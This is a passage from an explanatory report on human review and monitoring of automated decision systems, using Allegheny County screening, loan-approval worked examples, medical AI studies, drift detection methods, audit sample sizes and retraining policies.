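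Cheng and Chouldechova compared Allegheny County screeners hired before the county introduced its screening tool with those hired later. Each extra point on the tool's score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for senior staff and 1.1 for newer staff. Between the lowest and highest scores, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for senior staff and 21 for newer staff.

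The newer screeners followed the score a little more closely, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that they were worse at compensating for the fault. This is mildly reassuring, but the newer screeners had at most a few years in the job and worked alongside colleagues who had learned it without the tool. The study cannot show how a team would perform once all those colleagues had left.

Loan officers also learn little from their mistakes. If an officer wrongly confirms a decline, the applicant goes elsewhere and the officer never finds out about the mistake. While the model works well, a slow decline in officers' judgement would barely affect the lender's results. It would matter most after a sudden change, when the model's advice is poor and the lender needs officers who can assess applications without it.

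### From recognising an error to changing the decision

Reviewers who suspect an error don't always act on it, especially if overruling the system takes more work than accepting its output. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure. Those participants rejected fewer figures than the others, missing more errors but also wrongly rejecting fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the others'.

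In Allegheny County, the extra step was getting a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case. Fogliato and colleagues found signs that mistaken flags led to needless investigations. Screeners tended to investigate these cases more often, and the investigations led to services less often, but with 41 cases, neither result was conclusive. One of the Colorado teams worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score".

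An approval step discourages good overrides as well as bad ones, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that, with such a step, the lender's reviewers corrected 50% of the errors they recognised instead of 80%, and overturned 2% of right declines instead of 10%. They would then correct 330 wrong declines and overturn ten right ones, leaving 1,280 errors instead of 1,122. But the saving would rise slightly, from 278 units to 280, because each bad loan costs five times as much as a good one earns.

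### Whether discretion does more good than harm

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies demand. Requiring it can legitimise a flawed tool, because an agency can point to the person overseeing it instead of showing that the tool works. That person may also take the blame when the tool fails. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

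The EDPS considers many common assumptions about human monitoring too optimistic. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for safeguards beyond human checks.

De-Arteaga and colleagues use the Allegheny results to defend human discretion. Because software faults are always possible and every model makes mistakes, they argue that designers should help people find and correct errors instead of removing them from the decision. Fogliato and colleagues add that the racial gap in investigations was smaller with screeners making the decisions. If the county had investigated the cases with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66% of cases involving black children and 51% of the others. With screeners, the figures were 62% and 53%.

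Discretion can also widen such gaps. Fogliato and colleagues note that judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk predictions more often for black defendants than for white ones.

The Allegheny case also supports part of Green's argument. Screeners corrected many individual decisions, but the fault remained for two and a half years after the tool's launch. They may even have made the fault harder to notice by unknowingly making up for wrong scores, since fewer bad decisions resulted.

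A third view is that overrides make decisions worse wherever the model is more accurate than its reviewers. Fogliato and colleagues cite several studies of pricing and stock management in which overrides harmed performance. After a field experiment in the car industry, Kesavan and Kushwaha urged companies to reconsider whether managers should be able to override such tools. In a laboratory study that Cheng and Chouldechova describe, online workers who saw a risk score for defendants made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's.

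But whether an override helps depends on who is right in the cases where the reviewer steps in, even when the model is more accurate on average. Store managers improved on automatic stock orders when they considered things the software ignored, such as the cost of handling goods in the shop. At the lender, an officer who overturned declines at random after the drift would lose an average of 0.875 units per case, because 31% of those applicants would default. In the worked example, only 50 of the 578 applicants whom reviewers approve (9%) default, well below the break-even rate of 17%. To achieve that rate, the officers would need information that the model lacks, as the Allegheny screeners had.

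Rejecting a correct output can be as harmful as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

Two recent medical studies show how well AI can perform with doctors or compared with them. The first, by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without AI, and false alarms did not increase. This is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can work better than radiologists alone. However, the trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it did not test how often radiologists reject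 a wrong AI output, or whether AI alone would have done better or worse than the combination.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's account of the study, reports that the system was right in 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%.

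A physician who replaced the system's answer at every disagreement would reduce the number of right answers from 83 to 36 out of 100 difficult cases. A physician who changed only a few answers could still help if most of those changes were in the 17 cases the system got wrong. The study did not test whether physicians can identify those cases, because its physicians solved the cases themselves instead of reviewing the system's answers.

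## Monitoring a system and choosing which decisions people review

A reviewer sees one case at a time, so it is hard for them to notice drift, which is a change in rates. In the month of concept drift, the lender's share of wrong decisions rises from 12% to 16%. Suppose the lender thinks there is a 5% chance of drift, and a reviewer then checks one decision and finds it wrong. A wrong decision is 1.33 times as likely with drift as without it (16/12), so the chance of drift rises only to 6.6%.

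Finding many wrong decisions would be strong evidence that the model has drifted, but only if someone counts both the wrong decisions and the correct ones. A reviewer may notice what is causing drift, for example because several applicants mention the same jump in their mortgage payments. But to find out whether the model has become less accurate, the lender has to compare error rates over hundreds of cases.

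### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its decisions with what happened. This is slow for loans. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that default usually means three missed payments within 12 months, and a bank can check its predictions only when that period is over. The lender makes 120,000 decisions a year. If concept drift adds 400 errors a month, the lender makes 4,800 extra errors before it has complete outcomes for the first month's loans.

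Fraud cases resolve faster, but a company still waits 30 to 180 days to learn which payments were fraudulent, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that drift is most likely to go unnoticed during this wait, because the newest decisions have no known outcomes yet.

Once the outcomes are known, the lender can see that defaults on a month's 8,400 approved loans have risen from 300 to 500, far more than the change of about 17 that chance would typically cause. The lender could get an earlier warning by counting missed first payments, although some borrowers who miss one catch up later.

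The lender never learns the outcomes for declined applicants unless it approves a random sample of them, as in the earlier example of an accuracy floor.

### Comparing today's applicants with the training data

While they wait for outcomes, banks check whether their applicants still resemble the people in the training data. The most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides applicants into groups, such as employment types or income bands, and calculates

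PSI = sum over all groups of (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P*/*q*)

where *q* is a group's share of the training data and *P* is its share now. When the lender's mix changes from 80% salaried and 20% self-employed to 50% of each, the calculation is:

- Salaried: (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.141
- Self-employed: (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.275

The index is the total, about 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial change.

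Under pure concept drift, each group's share stays the same, so every logarithm is ln(1), or 0, and the index is 0. Yet the lender makes 1,600 errors in that month, compared with 1,500 after the change in employment types. A low index is therefore not evidence that the model still works.

A bank can also apply the index to a model's outputs. In the label shift example, the share of applicants the model declines rises from 16% to 22%. With two groups, declined and approved, the index is only 0.02, although twice as many applicants would now default. Simply counting declines would detect the change, since they rise by 600 and chance would typically move them by about 37.

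The index misses this because its thresholds don't depend on the number of applicants, a weakness that du Pisanie and colleagues criticise. Even a small index can reflect a real change with 10,000 applicants, but with 100 applicants in ten equal groups, the index averages about 0.09 by chance alone. It becomes infinite if a group has no applicants left.

Significance tests have the opposite problem, because in a large sample they detect changes too small to matter. If men made up 50% of the training data and 50.5% of 100,000 new customers, one standard test would find the change statistically significant (*p* = 0.0015). A bank needs to know both how large a change is and whether chance could explain it.

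Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead in *dashi*, a free software library for health data. It compares each of two distributions with their average. The distance is always between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions with nothing in common, so it stays finite when a group is empty. The distance between the lender's old and new mixes of employment types is 0.27.

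None of these measures shows why the inputs changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new credit company that looks up everybody's credit record for a marketing campaign. Each lookup adds an enquiry to the person's file, so a model that links enquiries to higher risk raises everyone's predicted risk, although nobody has become riskier. Someone has to investigate the cause before the bank changes the model. The bank should also monitor each input separately, because two changes can cancel out in the average predicted risk.

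### Error-rate detectors and calibration checks

When outcomes are available, software can monitor the error rate directly. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) lists two well-known methods, the Drift Detection Method (DDM) and ADWIN.

After every decision, DDM updates the overall error rate *p* and its standard error *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*), where *i* is the number of decisions so far. It stores *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when the current *p* + *s* exceeds the stored *p* by two stored standard errors, and signals drift when the excess reaches three.

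Suppose the lender's error rate reaches its lowest point, 12%, after 10,000 decisions. The standard error is then 0.32 percentage points, so DDM signals drift when *p* + *s* reaches 12.97%. If 16% of decisions are wrong from then on, DDM signals drift after about 2,000 more decisions, or six days. After a year at 12%, it would need about 6,000 more, because the larger number of earlier decisions dilutes the new errors.

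ADWIN avoids this dilution by keeping only a window of recent decisions. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at many points and compares their error rates. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, it discards the older part. But both detectors rely on data about which decisions were wrong, so for loans the six days begin only when the outcomes arrive.

A lender can check calibration on approved loans by comparing predicted with observed default rates. Suppose the model predicted an average default risk of 2% for 6,000 of the 8,400 approved applicants and 7.5% for the other 2,400. These predictions imply 120 defaults in the safer group and 180 in the riskier one. After the drift, there are 300 and 200, so the observed rate exceeds the predicted rate by 3 percentage points in the safer group and 0.8 in the riskier one.

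The average gap, weighted by group size, is 2.4 points. This average is the expected calibration error. The separate gaps are more useful for finding the cause, because the lender can use them to narrow the search to applicants with low predicted risk. But the groups have to be large enough, because small ones can show gaps by chance. Among 100 customers with a 5% risk each, anything from one to nine defaults would be unsurprising.

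### How many decisions people need to check

If a person can tell whether a decision was right, an organisation does not have to wait for the outcome. It can draw a random sample of all decisions each month, have people check them and count the errors. Let *p*₀ be the normal error rate and *p*₁ the higher rate it wants to detect. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of decisions to check is about

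*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

For a rise from 12% to 16%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.535 and 0.309. Their sum divided by 0.04 is 21.1, which squared is about 445. The lender would expect to find 53 errors in a normal month and 71 after the drift, and would raise the alarm at 65.

This assumes reviewers are always right. If they catch only 60% of errors and never reject a correct decision, they find errors in 7.2% of decisions before the drift and 9.6% after it. The smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance. The last row of the table covers reviewers who also wrongly reject 5% of correct decisions.

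| Reviewers | Decisions they mark as wrong, before and after | Decisions to check | Hours, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 12% and 16% | 445 | 74 |
| Catch 60% of errors, no false alarms | 7.2% and 9.6% | 790 | 132 |
| Catch 60% of errors, reject 5% of correct decisions | 11.6% and 13.8% | 1,380 | 230 |

A reviewer at the lender spends 140 hours a month on cases, so the reviews in the middle row would take nearly all of one reviewer's time. Since 60% is probably too high for loans, the method works better for tasks whose answers a careful person can check, such as copying figures from bank statements.

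The sample has to include both approvals and declines, and reviewers must not choose the cases. A lender that tests every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift. The lender can use a second sample to confirm an alarm before changing anything.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece, warns that audits weaken as AI increases the number of decisions. If an insurer goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 and its reviewers still check 100, the share they check falls from 10% to 2%. This harms the people affected, because reviewers correct a smaller share of the wrong decisions. But the audit is no worse at detecting drift, because detection depends on the number of decisions checked and hardly at all on the percentage. A sample of 445 decisions is about as informative when drawn from 10,000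 as from a million.

Detecting a change in one group takes a much larger sample. A random sample of 445 of the lender's decisions includes only about 89 on self-employed applicants, so the lender would have to sample that group separately.

### Testing the reviewers

An audit can miss drift if the reviewers get worse at the same time as the model. Suppose the model's error rate rises from 12% to 16% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 45%. Reviewers find errors in 7.2% of decisions both before the change (0.12 × 0.60) and after it (0.16 × 0.45).

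To measure the catch rate, the lender can take old applications with known outcomes, attach wrong recommendations to some, and mix them all into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers catch 45 of 100 planted errors, the lender can divide the 7.2% by 0.45 to estimate a true error rate of 16%. This estimate is rough, because with 100 planted errors the catch rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The lender must also keep planted cases from leading to real decisions.

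Planted errors have to resemble real ones. A lender that plants only typing errors would overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch, because people catch typing errors far more often than errors they can find only by applying the rules. People also miss more errors when errors are rare, so planting many makes reviewers more alert. This improves the review, but the measured catch rate no longer applies once the planting stops.

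The ICO lists a variant of this test, which it calls mystery shopping, as an option. The organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The ICO does not report how well such tests work.

The ICO also expects organisations to log every override with the reviewer's reasons. Drift can show up in this log before any loan defaults. At the rates assumed earlier, the lender's reviewers make 502 overrides in a normal month and 578 after the drift. The monthly count would typically vary by about 19 by chance.

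More overrides can also mean that a new reviewer has joined or that staff have lost trust in the model, and fewer can mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention. The reasons reviewers write down help the lender tell these causes apart. If many of the additional overrides mention mortgage costs, the lender can start by checking how the model handles those costs.

When a reviewer overturns a decision to decline a loan application, the applicant gets the loan, and the lender eventually learns whether the reviewer was right. The log can't show this for declines that reviewers confirmed, because those applications didn't lead to loans.

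Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the model's output. This prevents the output from influencing their first judgement, and a growing gap between their judgements and the model's can be a sign of drift. It does not ensure that reviewers use the output well, since they may simply keep their first view, as the Colorado teams mostly did. It also takes longer, because reviewers must assess every case from scratch. A lender could use this procedure for a random sample of cases and show reviewers the score immediately in the rest.

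### Sending uncertain cases to people

Random samples are good for measuring error rates, but reviewers waste much of their time on correct decisions. To correct as many errors as possible, an organisation can let the model decide only when its confidence is high and send the other cases to people. Researchers call this selective prediction.

Suppose the lender sends reviewers the 1,000 applications closest to its threshold, and the model is wrong on 300 of them. The other 9,000 contain 900 errors, so the error rate of the automatic decisions falls from 12% to 10%. Reviewers also find errors in 30% of their files, compared with the 12% they would find in a random sample.

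*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states when a stricter confidence requirement reliably improves accuracy. The model's decisions in any band of confidence must not be more accurate, on average, than all its decisions above that band. If the model is right more often at 80% confidence than at 90%, raising the requirement from 80% to 90% removes some of its most accurate decisions. An organisation can check whether the condition holds on held-back data before it starts, but the result may not hold if the cases change.

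When a model has low confidence in a case, a loan officer with the same information faces the same uncertainty and may do no better. A system that uses a method called learning to defer therefore estimates how likely the expert and the model each are to be right, and hands over the case if the expert is at least as likely to be right. This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a lender would compare expected costs instead. It might then send reviewers every application from someone with an irregular income, even when the model is confident, because a reviewer can find out by phone whether the applicant has savings.

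Most such systems assume that an expert is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from 173 to 283 per thousand healthy women. If a model correctly cleared 78% of healthy women, the system should send their images to a radiologist early in the morning and to the model late in the morning.

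Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and adjusts how many cases it hands over to that expert. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was consistently more accurate than a standard system that ignores time. The experts were simulated, although in the photograph test their accuracy was based on records of real people. The method also requires finding out promptly whether the expert was right, so a lender that learns this a year later cannot use the method to tell whether a loan officer is tired today.

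### Why confidence can fail under drift

A model calculates its confidence with the same weights as its predictions, so if the weights are out of date, the confidence is too. In the lender's month of concept drift, people with large mortgages become riskier, but the model gives them the same scores as before. If all 400 additional errors are among the 9,000 applications the model is confident about, the error rate of the automatic decisions rises from 10% to 14.4%. The reviewers don't notice the change because they still find 300 errors in their 1,000 files.

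Confidence scores can become a poor guide to errors when inputs change. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs, adding artificial cloud, motion blur or noise at five levels of severity. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% of cases improved accuracy on the rest. This benefit shrank to zero as the images got worse, and for a few models it became slightly negative. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, but the models remained overconfident.

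Standard remedies helped little. Lehmann and colleagues rescaled the models' confidence using clean images, but under moderate cloud the calibration error of the models trained on satellite data barely changed, from 0.400 to 0.403. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The researchers damaged the images artificially. They also trained only a small final layer of each model, so fully retrained models might behave differently.

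*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a natural change, in which models had to detect cancer in images from a different hospital system. As the test images differed more from the training data, setting aside uncertain cases became a less effective way to leave the models with easy ones, and the models became "over-confidently wrong".

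Confidence can also stay high when information is missing. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a Gemini model answered questions about videos, and its confidence changed only modestly when it received a third as many frames.

The best signal for choosing which decisions people review depends on why the model is uncertain. Doku tested film recommendations and measured confidence by the number of past ratings. This worked when the model had too little data, for example about new users. When people's tastes changed over time, it worked no better than setting cases aside at random, because a long record of old ratings is a poor guide to current tastes. Measuring disagreement between several models, or giving weight to how recent the data were, worked better but did not solve the problem.

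An organisation can instead have people review the cases least like the training data. Lehmann and colleagues consider such signals of unfamiliarity more promising than confidence, though they leave open whether these would make predictions better calibrated. A lender could use them to spot a kind of applicant it has never seen, but not to detect pure concept drift, in which the same kinds of people apply as before. The lender therefore still needs people to review a random sample of the model's confident decisions about familiar applicants.

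### What to do after an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, the organisation has to decide whether the model should keep making decisions. The ICO suggests having a fallback, such as manual decisions or automated processing followed by a manual check, and agreeing in advance how long the organisation can rely on it while developers fix the fault.

The lender's two reviewers can assess about 1,680 applications a month at ten minutes each. It would need 12 reviewers to assess all 10,000. A realistic plan might have people decide only the applications from the affected group, such as applicants with large mortgages, and accept longer waiting times. The reviewers must also still be able to assess an application without the model.

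Going back to an earlier version of the model is faster than retraining, but it helps only if a recent update caused the problem. If the world has changed, the earlier version is even more out of date. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compares a simpler policy with one that can choose between retraining, raising an alert and rolling back. The more flexible policy retrained less often before the drift began on all five data streams in this comparison, but its overall results were as good or better on only one of them.

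Retraining also takes time. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making decisions until its replacement is in service. Many companies retrain on a schedule. In tests on malicious software, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that regular retraining gave much better results on average than not retraining, and that retraining only after detecting drift worked about as well as regular retraining.

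Rahman and Tabassum tested selective retraining on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. Their rule measures how much the inputs have changed since the previous year. It does nothing after a small change. After a moderate change, it recalibrates the probabilities if they have become inaccurate, which doesn't affect how applicants are ranked. After a large change, it retrains the model. Compared with retraining every year, the rule reduced costs by about 73% and made accuracy and calibration more stable, but the model ranked borrowers modestly less well.

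These savings depend on the assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the rule's thresholds using results from the same nine years on which they report its performance, so a lender choosing them in advance might do worse. The rule ignores small input changes even when accuracy has fallen, so it would not address the lender's concept drift.

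Retraining may slow the loss of accuracy without stopping it. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and tested it on four later periods. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. Retrained detectors scored 6% to 10% higher than the original, but their results also declined from period to period.

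The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because some of the retrained detectors had learned from transactions later than those in the test, which no company could do in practice. The fairest comparison is in the last period, where a detector trained on the previous period scored 0.22 and the original scored 0.20. Fraud also became rarer, which lowers precision even if a detector works as well as before. These detectors looked for unusual transactions without learning from known fraud, and a model that did learn from known fraud showed no significant loss of performance on the same data.

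Reviewers need new explanations after a model is retrained. Ozechi changed the inputs listed as most important in the old detector's explanations. This affected retrained detectors only 72% to 77% as much as changing the inputs listed in the new explanations. A loan officer who still relies on the old model's explanations may therefore misjudge the new model.

### How reviewers' mistakes enter the next model

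The ICO warns that reviewers can introduce errors that a system would not otherwise have made. This can happen if the lender uses reviewers' decisions as training labels. After the drift, reviewers leave 1,022 of the 1,600 declines in place, and 572 of those applicants would have repaid. If the lender records all 1,022 as defaults, 56% of these labels are wrong. The next model learns to decline similar people, and reviewers add another wrong label each time they confirm a wrong decline.

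Training a model only on real outcomes avoids wrong labels but can still make its predictions wrong. Of the 578 applicants whom reviewers approve after an initial decline, 9% default, because the reviewers asked about savings and chose well. Among all 1,600 declined applicants, 31% would default. The application form does not ask about savings, so a model trained on the 578 loans may predict a 9% risk for every similar applicant. If it approved all 1,600 without review, the lender would gain 1,100 units from good loans and lose 2,500 on bad ones.

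The lender can prevent this by recording what reviewers found and using it as an input. It can also use its random approvals of declined applicants to estimate the default rate of the whole group. If the lender logs each reviewer's decisions, as the ICO recommends, it can remove an unreliable reviewer's decisions from the training data.

### Questions that remain open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used three workshops and a review of 87 papers to identify problems in monitoring AI in use. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes late or missing outcomes, the difficulty of detecting drift and the cost of human checks as barriers. It focuses on generative AI, though Rao, Keller and colleagues consider the ideas relevant to other models. The report does not test any solutions.

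It leaves open who should monitor a system and who has to fix the problems they find. This matters when one company builds a model and another uses it. For example, a lender may see the defaults on its loans, while only the supplier can retrain the model. Participants also asked whether the amount of monitoring should depend on the risk of each use, and whether the measures developers use before release are still suitable afterwards.

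Rao and colleagues found no agreed way to combine automated monitoring with human checks. Automated monitors can cover every decision, but without data on outcomes they cannot detect whether a change in the inputs has made decisions worse. People can sometimes tell, but only for a small number of cases.

There is also no settled answer on how often to monitor or what should trigger a new evaluation. The sample-size calculation gives part of the answer for the lender. If its reviewers were always right and checked 445 decisions a month, the lender would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 16% in the first month. If they checked 100 a month, the lender would need about four and a half months of results for the same chance, and would make about 1,800 additional errors in the meantime.
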